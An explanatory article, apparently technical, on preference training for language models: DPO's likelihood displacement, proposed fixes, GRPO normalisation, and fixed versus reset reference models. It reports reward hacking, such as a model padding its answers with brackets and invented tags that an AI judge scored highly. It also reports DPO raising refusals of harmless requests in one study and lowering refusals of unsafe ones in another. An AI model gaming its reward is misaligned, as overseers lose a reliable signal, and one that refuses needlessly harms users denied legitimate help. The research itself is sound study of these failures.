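Here π is the policy in training and π_ref is the *reference policy*, usually the model as it was before this stage (developers can also update it along the way). *KL divergence* measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets its weight. The best policy gives each answer y the probability

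π(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding a constant to every score multiplies e^(r/β) and Z by the same factor, so the policy stays the same.

### A loss that falls as the good answer gets rarer

In 2023, Rafael Rafailov and colleagues found a shortcut called *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). They rearranged the formula to express an answer's score through its probability, as β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z. Both answers to a prompt have the same Z, so it cancels from the difference. Putting that difference into the Bradley–Terry model gives a loss that developers can minimise directly, without a reward model:

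loss = −ln σ( β ln(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − β ln(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)) )

where y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one.

*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) considers a case in which the reference policy gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.4 and the rejected answer 0.1. The table shows three results that training could produce from this starting point. With β = 1, the loss is ln(1 + 1/R), where R is the factor by which training has multiplied the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's.

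| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | All other answers | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Preferred answer rises | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Both fall | 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.795 | 0.10 |
| Both fall further | 0.02 | 0.0005 | 0.9795 | 0.10 |

The loss is lower when both answers become rare than when training works as intended. The loss is also the same whether the preferred answer ends with a probability of 0.2 or 0.02.

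DPO measures how much the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers have changed from a fixed baseline, the reference policy, and subtracts one change from the other. A change measured from a fixed baseline normally has a restoring force, but the subtraction cancels it. If both probabilities fall to a tenth, both terms in the loss fall by β ln 10 and the difference stays the same. A variant called IPO sets a target for the difference so that training does not widen it forever, but its loss also depends only on the difference.

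### Where the lost probability goes

When a model is trained only on which answer is better, the loss can fall even as the preferred answers become less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this *likelihood displacement* in *Unintentional Unalignment*. If the rejected answers also become less likely, other answers must become more likely, because probabilities add up to 1.

In their simplest experiment, Razin and colleagues used statements that a model had to agree or disagree with in one word. They first trained each model by imitation to give the preferred word, then trained it with DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred word's probability during DPO training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

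| Model | Training pair | Probability of the preferred word | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No and Never, among others |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes, among others |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Yes and Yeah, among others |

The largest fall in probability was harmless, because it went to the same word written differently. But when the two words in the pair were similar, much of the lost probability went to words with the opposite meaning.

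A language model represents the prompt and each possible next word as lists of numbers, and a word is more likely the better its list matches the prompt's. Training the model to prefer No to Never moves the prompt's list in the direction of No's list minus Never's. Suppose each list is a single number for how negative a word is: −1 for Yes, 1 for No and 2 for Never. No minus Never is −1, so training moves the prompt towards the less negative end, where Yes is. If the probabilities start at 0.8 for No, 0.1 for Never and 0.1 for Yes, moving the prompt by one unit changes them to 0.51 for No, 0.02 for Never and 0.47 for Yes. A second unit changes them to 0.13, 0.002 and 0.87. No is now 59 times as likely as Never, up from 8 times, but the model usually answers Yes.

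Something similar happened when Razin and colleagues trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. For each request, the model wrote two answers. A refusal counted as better than a non-refusal, and a reward model broke ties. Both models already refused often, so for over 70% of the requests both answers were refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The rates fell similarly on requests held back for testing. The training had no competing aim, such as helpfulness, that could explain the change.

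Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, found the opposite problem. When they trained models from eight families on a public safety dataset, DPO made the models much safer but also more likely to refuse harmless requests. The two results are compatible because the loss does not determine where the probability goes.

Displacement is often harmless. DPO has made many models better at following instructions, and Razin and colleagues take this as a sign that the lost probability usually goes to answers that are about as good. Displacement seems riskier in mathematics. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several reports that DPO made models worse at mathematics and reasoning, where only a few answers are correct.

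The fall in a whole answer's probability can also exaggerate how much a model has changed. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) looked at individual *tokens*, the words and parts of words that a model writes one at a time, in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*. After DPO, the log-probability of most tokens had moved by less than 2.5, but a typical answer contained one token whose log-probability had fallen by about 10, making it about 22,000 times less likely. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so one such token is enough to make the whole answer far less likely. This helps explain how a model can write better answers while its training examples become less likely.

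Some reports of displacement describe a milder effect. In a model for images and text, *ACPO* (2026) found that the average DPO score of the preferred answers rose and then fell back to about +2, while the average for the rejected answers fell to −25. A positive score means an answer is still more likely than under the reference policy, so by Razin and colleagues' definition the preferred answers had not been displaced.

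### The dispute over the cause

Researchers disagree about whether to blame the data or the loss. Razin and colleagues blame pairs that are too similar, as judged by the model's internal representations. If H⁺ and H⁻ are the sums of the internal lists of numbers that the model produces while reading the two answers, their measure of similarity is

H⁺ · H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

They sorted a large preference dataset by this measure, took five groups of 512 pairs ranging from the lowest scores to the highest, and trained on each group separately. The more similar the two answers in each pair were, the more the probability of the preferred answers fell. In the least similar group, the preferred answers became more likely. The number of characters that differed between the answers did not predict the falls.

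Ordinary datasets contain many pairs of identical or nearly identical answers. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports one in the widely used UltraFeedback dataset in which both the preferred and rejected answers were "Female." An exact duplicate is harmless because the two halves of the update cancel, but a near-duplicate is worse because training has to widen a gap between answers that are almost the same.

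Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, partly attribute the fall in preferred answers' probabilities to similarities between different pairs. After one training step on a single pair, the preferred answer's probability rose and the rejected one's fell, as intended. After one step on many pairs, the probabilities of many preferred answers fell, because an update for one answer also affects related ones. But the one-word experiments show that longer training on a single prompt can also lower the preferred answer's probability, so this can happen without a large dataset.

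The other explanation is that the loss causes the problem. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call the problem *likelihood underdetermination*, meaning that the loss stays the same if the log-probabilities of both answers shift by the same amount. They prove that if the loss covered every possible pair of answers, it would split into two parts. One part raises or lowers each answer's probability according to how often it beats the others. The other compares the model with the reference policy across all pairs of answers, and is zero only when the two match. The second part needs no human judgements, so a designer could apply it to any answers. Standard DPO applies it only to labelled pairs, and it then no longer fixes the level of the log-probabilities.

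*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) traces the gap to the shape of the KL penalty. Let t be an answer's probability divided by its probability under the reference policy. The penalty is the average of t ln t over all answers, weighted by the reference policy. The function t ln t is zero at t = 1, but its lowest value is −0.37, at t = 0.37. The average over the labelled answers alone can therefore fall below zero, although the average over all answers can't, because if some answers become rarer, others must become more common.

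Pipano and colleagues prove that the DPO loss is the same whether the penalty covers all answers or only the labelled ones. If it covers only the labelled ones, every optimal policy cuts their probability to 37% of its original value or less whenever some unlabelled answer would score at least as high. Such an answer nearly always exists, because only two of the countless possible answers are labelled.

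Cho and colleagues instead emphasise the rejected answer's influence on training. The slope of the loss with respect to an answer's probability is inversely proportional to that probability. If the preferred answer has a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1, the slope is four times as steep for the rejected answer, and the imbalance grows as the rejected answer becomes less likely.

Razin and colleagues' own experiments suggest that both camps are partly right. The loss allows both answers in a pair to become less likely, and training on pairs of similar answers makes this happen. Neither the loss nor the data causes displacement alone. The same loss made preferred answers more likely when the pairs were dissimilar, and adding a term that rewards the preferred answer's own probability prevented the drop in refusals on the same refusal data.

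### Putting a level back

That added term is the most common remedy. The loss becomes DPO's loss minus α ln π(y⁺), so it depends on the preferred answer's own probability as well as the gap. A related method, DPOP, adds a penalty only when the preferred answer's probability falls below its value under the reference policy.

Cho and colleagues object that the first method is hard to balance. With the common settings β = 0.1 and α = 1, the added term pulls on the preferred answer at least ten times as strongly as DPO does. DPO's pull also weakens as the gap widens, while the added term's does not. In their example, α = 0.1 was too weak to fix the problem and α = 10 moved the model far from the reference policy. They propose replacing the rejected answer's probability in the loss with a mixture, λπ(y⁻) + (1 − λ)π_ref(y⁻). Driving the rejected answer's probability to zero then lowers the loss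 by only a limited amount. If the loss never rises during training, the preferred answer keeps at least a fraction 1 − λ of its original probability.

Yang and colleagues multiply the rejected answer's term by a number f slightly below 1. Lowering both answers' log-probabilities by c then reduces the gap in the loss by β(1 − f)c, so the loss now increases when both fall together. But a smaller f also makes the model worse at separating good answers from bad ones.

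Holding the total probability of the two answers steady is gentler than always pushing the preferred one up. Im and colleagues add the penalty

λ · ( ln [ (π(y⁺) + π(y⁻)) / (π_ref(y⁺) + π_ref(y⁻)) ] )²

using an average probability per token, so that long answers don't dominate. If the total in the earlier example stays at 0.5, the only way to make the preferred answer 40 times as likely as the rejected one is to raise it to about 0.49. The next table gives each model's win rate against GPT-4 with a correction for length, and in brackets the average change on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning.

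| Training | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2 | 18.8 | 4.5 |
| DPO | 23.7 (−2.8) | 21.7 (−3.3) | 9.0 (−1.6) |
| DPO, pair's total held steady | 25.5 (−1.0) | 25.0 (+3.0) | 9.9 (+0.7) |
| DPO with an added likelihood term | 20.1 (+3.9) | 4.1 (+0.5) | 2.7 (−4.9) |
| DPOP | 18.2 (+0.8) | 15.9 (+1.4) | 4.4 (+1.3) |

Holding the total steady gave better results than plain DPO on both measures in all three models. Im and colleagues put the gain in win rate for Llama at over 20%, but it works out to 15% from their figures. The two older remedies protected knowledge and reasoning in most cases but lost much or all of DPO's gain in win rate. Adding a similar penalty to SimPO, which has no reference policy, had mixed results.

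Guo and colleagues restore the missing part of the loss by treating all unlabelled answers as a single answer. Its probability is 1 minus the total probability of the labelled answers, so calculating it takes almost no extra computation. In the earlier example, this probability grows from 0.5 to 0.98 when the probabilities of both labelled answers fall, and the restored part of the loss penalizes that growth. With each method at its best setting, Mistral-7B scored 20.2 on the same kind of win rate when trained with their method and 18.4 with DPO. On a test of following precise instructions, it scored 29.0 with their method and 19.2 with DPO. DPO was slightly ahead on a science test.

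Another of their experiments shows that leaving the level open isn't the only problem. As training with DPO went on, a second model's answers became much longer and won fewer comparisons, while answers under the new method stayed about the same. But under KTO, which judges answers one at a time, answers also more than doubled in length, and the win rate fell by 6.6 points.

Pipano and colleagues change the shape of the penalty. They call a penalty *displacement-resistant* if its lowest point is at t = 1 or above. Their loss, SquaredPO, uses the penalty (ln t)²/2, which is lowest at t = 1. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise online posts and measured how often its summaries beat those of the original model.

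| Passes through the data | DPO (%) | SquaredPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8 | 50.8 |
| 2 | 45.0 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 34.7 | 51.0 |

SquaredPO prevented the damage from long training, though the model was hardly better than before training. Changes in the probability of individual answers show that DPO lacks a restoring force. Of the preferred answers that became less likely in the first pass, 99.6% became less likely again in each of the next three passes under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO.

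Pipano and colleagues prove that their condition is necessary but not that it is sufficient, and the earlier example suggests that it isn't. With β = 1, the SquaredPO loss is 0.17 when the preferred answer's probability rises to 0.6 and the rejected one's falls to 0.05, but almost exactly zero when they fall to 0.2 and 0.005. So the new loss, too, can reach its lowest values when both answers have become less likely. In the summarisation experiment, the preferred answers still became less likely on average, though by much less.

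Cherednichenko and Klypa anchor the preferred and rejected answers separately, each with a penalty of ln cosh(½ ln t). In the earlier example, the two penalties add up to 0.08 when the preferred answer rises, 0.91 when both fall and 2.81 when both fall further. Their method was nearly as safe as DPO, without the extra refusals or the loss of quality. However, the comparison favours their method because they tuned it but ran the others with published default settings.

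A developer can also change the data instead of the loss. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of refusal pairs whose two answers were least similar, and this raised refusal rates more than adding a likelihood term did. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more. Having to discard at least 85% of a dataset is a major drawback, and *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues that difficult pairs are worth keeping if training handles them differently. Its method did better than both DPOP and the added likelihood term in tests on Llama-3-8B.

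### Scoring an answer against its group

DPO usually learns from a fixed collection of answers. In *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* in 2024, the model in training writes several new answers to each prompt. A program or a reward model gives each answer a reward rᵢ, and training uses

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

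Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. The average is a baseline that differs from prompt to prompt and rises as the model improves. GRPO raised the accuracy of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model on the MATH test from 46.8% to 51.7%.

Suppose a reward model marks answers out of 100.

| Marks in the group | Values of A |
|---|---|
| 12, 10, 10, 8 | 1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |
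| 92, 90, 90, 88 | 1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |
| 10.02, 10, 10, 9.98 | 1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |

The best answer in the bad group, with 12 marks, gets a strong push upwards, and an answer with 88 marks gets an equally strong push downwards. This would be reasonable if the formula only subtracted the average, since an answer with 12 marks is an improvement for a model that usually gets 10. Subtracting the same number from every reward for a prompt makes the individual updates less noisy without changing the direction training moves the model on average.

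GRPO also has a safeguard that DPO lacks. If probability moves to a bad answer that nobody compared, the model soon writes that answer and it earns a low reward. This safeguard is only as reliable as the reward. If all the answers in a group are wrong but the reward model scores one higher for being neater, training reinforces neatness.

Dividing by the standard deviation is harder to defend. The differences in the last group of the table are a hundred times smaller than those in the first, yet they produce the same updates. If differences that small are only noise in the reward model, the noise changes the trained model as much as real differences would, and the errors can accumulate as in a random walk.

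When answers are graded only as right or wrong, the division changes how much each prompt counts. If one answer in eight is right, it scores 0.875 before the division and 2.65 after it. If four in eight are right, each scores 0.5 before and 1 after. The division therefore makes a single right answer count 2.65 times as much as one of four, up from 1.75 times. Prompts that the model nearly always gets right gain weight in the same way.

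In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Zichen Liu and colleagues proposed dropping both this division and a division by each answer's length, which had made a long wrong answer lose less per token than a short one. In their comparison, the corrected method earned about as much reward as GRPO, and its wrong answers were much shorter. Because they removed both divisions together, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by the spread.

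The model learns nothing from a group in which every answer gets the same reward. Hu and colleagues addressed this by giving partial credit. DAPO, a 2025 method from Qiying Yu and colleagues, instead discards such groups and draws new prompts. A 32-billion-parameter model trained with plain GRPO scored 30% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Four other changes raised the score to 42%, and discarding the uniform groups then raised it to 50%.

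### What two weak answers can teach

Developers have good reasons to collect comparisons despite these problems. A strict rater might give two answers 3 and 5 out of 10, while a lenient one gives them 6 and 8. They disagree about both scores but agree on which answer is better and by how much, because each rater's strictness shifts both scores by the same amount. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), Nihar Shah and colleagues found that online workers' comparisons on a variety of tasks were less noisy than their scores and usually quicker to make. But a comparison contains less information than a score, so scores can be the better choice when raters are consistent.

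A second advantage is that the training answers don't have to be good. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pairs of answers from weaker models. Training it to imitate the better answer in each pair, which is a level objective, lowered its average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. Training the original model with DPO to prefer the better answer over the worse one raised the average from 63.9 to 64.5.

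Geng and colleagues then tried this at the scale of a real training project. The developers of Tülu 3, an openly documented model, used answers from large models and had GPT-4o judge them, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues started from the same partly trained model as the Tülu 3 developers, but took every preferred answer from one small model and every rejected answer from an even smaller one, without using a judge.

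| Preference data | Average on 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 57.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B over Qwen 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3B over Llama 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 3B over Qwen 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | 63.0 |

Qwen 1.5B averages only 45.8 on these benchmarks, so even a teacher that scored 11 points below its student was useful. When GPT-4o judged a set of these pairs, it agreed 80.5% of the time that the larger model's answer was better. Training on GPT-4o's judgements instead gave a similar result, 62.9.

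Geng and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which a student learns to sort points into two classes. The better teacher is closer to the right direction than the worse one, so the difference between them points partly in the right direction, even if both teachers are poor. The rest of the difference is error. With many dimensions, that error rarely lines up with the student's own mistakes, so the student improves at first. If training goes on too long, the student also learns the teachers' errors.

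A difference between two answers gives a direction but no stopping point, as another of their experiments shows. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote 5.9 bold section headings per answer. After DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings beat one with two, it wrote 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. Training it to imitate the three-heading answers instead lowered the number to 4.4. Imitation came much closer if three was the right number, though DPO would have done extremely well if more headings were always better.

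The preferred answer also has to be sufficiently better than the rejected one, and the answers can't be too much better than the student's own. Across 21 datasets built from pairs of Qwen models, results improved as the quality gap between the paired answers grew to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Two datasets made the model worse than no preference training. In both, the preferred answers came from the largest model, with 72 billion parameters, and the rejected ones from models with 32 or 14 billion. During training on these pairs, the preferred and rejected answers both became less likely. Geng and colleagues suspect that this did more damage than usual because even the rejected answers were much better than the student's own.

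## Should a model be held to its starting point or to its last version?

Comparisons set no stopping point, so something else has to limit how far training moves the model. In RLHF, this limit comes from the KL penalty, which grows as the policy departs from the reference policy. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a policy trained only to maximise the learned reward may exploit the reward model's errors. Those errors tend to get worse during training, because the policy starts to write answers unlike the earlier model's answers that the reward model learned from.

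If the developer keeps the starting model as the reference throughout, the penalty pulls the model back toward its starting point. If the developer replaces the reference with the latest model from time to time, the penalty drops to zero at each replacement and then resists a return to the starting point as much as any other change.

### A limit on each update

Methods such as GRPO also limit the size of each update, and this limit is easy to confuse with the KL penalty. It comes from *trust-region* methods, which keep a policy close to the version that produced the latest data. The ratio r is an answer's probability under the policy being trained, divided by its probability under the policy that generated the current batch. Training stops reinforcing a change once r leaves a set range.

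In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) used a clipping range of 0.8 to 1.4 for a long training run at NVIDIA. If an answer starts a batch with a probability of 0.10, raising it above 0.14 in that batch does not improve the objective further. But the next batch starts from 0.14, and six such rises take the probability from 0.10 to 0.75. The run also had a separate penalty on KL divergence from a reference policy.

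*Simple Flow Gradient* (2026) measured how each tool affects policies for robot tasks. The table shows how far the policy ended up from its start and how long its path was.

| Restraint | Distance from the start | Length of the path |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 | About 1,400 |
| Limit on each update | 2.3 | 80 |
| Penalty for distance from the start | 1.1 | About 430 |

The limit made the path much shorter, but the policy still ended twice as far from its start as it did with the penalty.

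### What a chain of small steps permits

Suppose a policy's output is a single number y, drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a variance of 1, and training can move only the mean, μ. The logarithm of the density at y is −(y − μ)²/2 plus a constant. The KL divergence of the new policy from the old one is the average difference between their log densities when the new policy produces y:

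KL = average of [(y − μ_old)² − (y − μ_new)²]/2

The average of (y − μ_new)² is the variance, 1. The average of (y − μ_old)² is 1 + (μ_new − μ_old)². Subtracting gives

KL = (μ_new − μ_old)²/2

A developer who allows a divergence of 0.1 per round allows the mean to move by up to √0.2, or 0.447. Ten such moves in the same direction add up to 4.47, and the divergence from the start is then 4.47²/2 = 10. This is 100 times the limit for one round because divergence grows with the square of the distance.

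Suppose the policy produces ten independent numbers, and each round moves the mean of a different one by 0.447. After ten rounds, the divergence from the starting point is half the sum of the squared moves, or ½ × 10 × 0.2 = 1. Moves in random directions give the same result on average, as in a random walk.

| Rounds | Limit of 0.1 from the start | Limit of 0.1 per round, unrelated directions | Limit of 0.1 per round, same direction |
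|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 1,000 |

At a divergence of 0.1, the old and new bell curves overlap by 82%. The overlap falls to 48% at a divergence of 1 and to 2.5% at 10.

Changes accumulate similarly under a penalty for departing from a reference model if the developer resets the reference after each round. In the formula for the best policy under RLHF, training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score and β is the penalty weight, and then rescales. After a reset, the next round multiplies by the same factor again. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, conclude that the best policy after k rounds is the same as with a fixed reference and a penalty weight of β/k. Suppose two answers start out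 equally likely, their scores differ by 1, and β is 1. With a fixed reference, the better-scoring answer becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other, however long training lasts. After ten rounds with resets, it is about 22,000 times as likely.

*Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025) derives that the final policy depends on the sum of the rewards when the reward differs from round to round. Errors in the rewards therefore add up, and a bias that recurs in every round, such as one towards long answers, adds up faster than random errors. Real differences in quality also add up, so resetting the reference model strengthens whatever the rewards repeatedly favour, whether right or wrong.

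### Evidence for moving the reference

The method of updating the reference during DPO training comes from Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*. They call it TR-DPO, after trust-region methods. In a *soft update*, each training step replaces the reference's parameters with a mixture:

new reference = α · current policy + (1 − α) · old reference

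In a *hard update*, the developer copies the current policy into the reference every τ steps. In a *soft update*, the developer moves the reference a fraction α of the way toward the current policy at each step. With α = 0, the reference never moves, which is ordinary DPO. With α = 0.6, one of the values used, the reference trails a steadily moving policy by only two-thirds of a training step, so it barely restrains the policy.

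Their argument is about the shape of the DPO loss, which flattens as the measured gap between the preferred and rejected answers widens. If both answers have started to become less likely by then, the flat loss may do little to reverse the fall. Resetting the reference returns the gap to zero, where the loss is most curved. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, an instruction-following test. Both starting models are 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.

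| Starting model and method | Fixed reference | Soft updates | Hard updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefly trained, DPO | 18.2 | 27.3 | 27.7 |
| Briefly trained, IPO | 14.4 | 29.5 | 28.1 |
| Briefly trained, KTO | 14.2 | 14.7 | 16.5 |
| Meta's chat version, DPO | 40.3 | 43.5 | 42.8 |
| Meta's chat version, IPO | 35.6 | 43.6 | 42.6 |
| Meta's chat version, KTO | 33.1 | 37.9 | 41.3 |

The fixed-reference figures come from an earlier paper whose set-up Gorbatovski and colleagues copied. Their own tests with older models gave weaker results. TR-DPO won more often than it lost against DPO in eight of twelve comparisons, and with a 6.9-billion-parameter model the soft version lost on both tasks. They also found that models trained with a moving reference ended further from the starting model, but at the same distance gave better answers than models trained with ordinary DPO. Lowering β under a fixed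 reference did not achieve the same result.

A different argument, from long reinforcement-learning runs, is that a fixed reference eventually blocks improvement. *Scaling Up RL* describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for about 16,000 GPU-hours. As the model moved away from its reference, the KL penalty could come to dominate the loss, which made the updates smaller. When the team simply extended the first run, scores on programming problems fell sharply. They then reset the reference to a recent version of the model, reset the optimiser (the part of the training software that sets the size of each update) and continued with the same settings. Scores rose again, and the team repeated the resets when progress stalled.

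Each reset changed both the reference and the optimiser, and some later resets coincided with new data or more answers per prompt. The run therefore shows that training can continue well past the point where it had stalled, but it does not show that the new reference was the cause.

Ackermann and colleagues tested resets under more controlled conditions. They trained models to summarise online posts, using a large reward model in place of human judges. The training reward came from a second reward model, trained on the large model's judgements, so the researchers could check whether a higher training reward meant better summaries. The table shows how often the large model scored the trained models' summaries above those in the dataset.

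| Model | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO, resets | DPO, fixed reference | TR-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2 | 78.1 | 45.9 | 45.5 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5 | 76.4 | 68.0 | 66.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1 | 70.2 | 48.5 | 49.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5 | 82.0 | 71.6 | 73.4 |

Resetting the reference gave large gains in three of four models under GRPO, but TR-DPO did about as well as DPO. On a second task, following general instructions, GRPO scored 17.4, 27.1 and 49.2 for three model sizes with resets, and 16.9, 27.6 and 52.8 with a fixed reference.

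Resets worked better than a weaker penalty, although by the formula with β/k the two should have worked equally well. Resets also worked better than a penalty that weakened step by step on the same schedule. At a comparable training reward, the models trained with resets wrote better summaries. Ackermann and colleagues attribute this to the 200 training steps between resets, which give the reward time to level off and the policy time to settle where small changes to it barely affect the reward. They found that the reward model was more accurate for such policies, so the next round began with a more reliable reward. If they are right, the benefit comes from training longer before each reset, and resetting more often would remove it.

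The clearest case of a fixed reference blocking progress comes from diffusion models, which many image generators use. In *Elucidating the Design Space of Regression-based Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2026), three versions with a frozen reference ended with a training reward of about 0.25, while a version whose reference followed the policy reached 0.98. But freezing the reference does not always stop progress. An existing method called RAM also freezes its reference, and it reached 0.71 in the paper's own version and 1.00 in the original, though it multiplies the reward signal by 100 and starts from a better model. All these figures are training rewards, which can rise without any improvement in quality.

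### Evidence against following the last version

After each round of *iterative DPO*, the latest model writes new answers, a judge picks better and worse ones, and that model becomes the reference for the next round. Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, argue that this passes mistakes in the preferences from round to round. They instead average the parameters of the models from all rounds so far, including the starting model, using weights learned from preference data. An added term discourages reliance on a single model.

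The experiment used a version of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, trained for three rounds on pairs of answers, with the preferred and rejected answers deliberately swapped in some pairs. The table shows how often another AI model preferred the trained models' answers to the starting model's. Both methods use the starting model as the reference in round one, so their first results are identical.

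| Pairs swapped | Round 1 | Round 2, latest model | Round 3, latest model | Round 2, merged model | Round 3, merged model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 | 66.1 | 70.8 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 | 62.9 | 68.4 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 | 57.4 | 58.9 |
| 50% | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 | 51.3 | 50.1 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 | 48.5 | 46.4 |

With 10% of pairs swapped, ordinary iterative DPO peaked in round two and fell by 1.8 points in round three. That drop could be chance in a test of 1,000 prompts, but on prompts from a different dataset the win rate fell from 57.4% to 51.1%, which is less likely to be chance. With 70% swapped, most labels are wrong, and the model got worse in every round. The merged reference only slowed that decline.

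Noise can't fully explain the merged reference's advantage, which by round three was 8.7 points with 10% of pairs swapped and still 6.9 points with none swapped. The learned weights also mattered, since a plain average of the models reached only 63.7% with 10% of pairs swapped. The experiment shows that the latest model was a worse reference than a mixture, but no version kept the starting model as the reference throughout, so it can't show whether that would have been better.

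Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) come closer to that comparison in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter model, collecting new simulated preferences and training a new reward model each time. Restarting from the original model in every round was the most robust choice, although it limited how much the model could improve. Models that continued from the last version often failed to recover from early rounds in which they had exploited the reward model. The starting point of each round and the reference changed together, so the reference alone may not explain the difference. Training each reward model on the preferences from all rounds, instead of only the latest, also improved results greatly.

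### What decides between them

Results from training without a KL penalty suggest that the reliability of the reward matters most. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped the penalty for tasks that a program can check, while the Kimi team kept it to stabilise training. Ackermann and colleagues compared training with and without the penalty on school mathematics problems, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model that initially solved 37.5% of them. When a program checked the answers, the model reached 72.9% without the penalty and 72.4% with it. When another language model judged the answers, it reached 55.5% with the penalty but fell to 1.9% without it. A smaller model trained the same way produced answers full of brackets and invented tags, which the judge scored highly. Resets loosen the restraint in stages instead of all at once, so they are safer when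 the reward is hard to exploit.

An example in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows how the choice of reference changes the effect of a wrong preference label. Suppose the log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one is −3 under the reference and −1 under the policy, with β = 1. DPO counts this as an improvement of 2 and reduces its push towards the preferred answer to 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the policy still makes the rejected answer 2.7 times as likely. Replacing the reference with the latest model resets the improvement to zero and raises the push to 0.5. The extra push is needed if the label is right, but if the label is wrong, it renews the pressure towards the worse answer.

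This example also shows that the quality of the starting model matters, because a fixed reference pulls the policy back towards that model's mistakes. Yuan and colleagues found that even a well-trained reference gave a higher probability to the rejected answer in about 45% of the pairs in a common dataset. They propose treating the reference as neutral on those pairs and keeping it in place on the others, which raises the push in the example to 0.73. This improved on DPO's scores by an average of 41% on general instruction-following tests, with the reference model still fixed.

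A good starting model strengthens the case for an anchor. *Scaling Up RL* notes that other teams had dropped the penalty because reasoning models naturally move far from where they began. It responds that this often applies to models without earlier fine-tuning, and that a small penalty still helped a model that could already reason coherently. In the TR-DPO results, moving the reference improved DPO by about 9 points with the weaker starting model but only about 3 with the stronger one.

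A recurring error grows with each reset, so experiments with three or four rounds can reveal early problems but are weak evidence about a model that goes through twenty. A developer can reduce the number of resets by resetting only when the task changes. *RefineFly* (2026), which trains drones to follow spoken or written directions, replaces the reference only between its two training stages. Li and colleagues do the same across easy, medium and hard examples.

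Replacing the reference model with the current one resets the KL divergence used in training to zero, so it no longer measures how far the model is from its original version. A developer who wants to know that distance has to keep the original model and measure against it separately.

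## Can a series of acceptable updates make a system worse?

Suppose a drug cures 80% of patients with a serious infection, and a company develops a new drug with fewer side effects. Giving some patients a placebo would be unethical, so the company tests its drug against the existing one. It only has to show that the new drug is not much less effective. Researchers call this a *non-inferiority trial*, and the largest loss of effectiveness they will accept is the *non-inferiority margin*.

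With a margin of 10 percentage points, a drug that cures 75% of patients can pass a large enough trial against one that cures 80%. If the next company compares its drug with the 75% drug, one that cures 70% can pass too. After ten such steps the cure rate is 30%, which may be no better than no treatment. This gradual loss is called *bio-creep*. It is the drift that occurs when a change objective has a moving baseline, because each trial limits only the latest loss, not the total.

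### How often it happens in medicine

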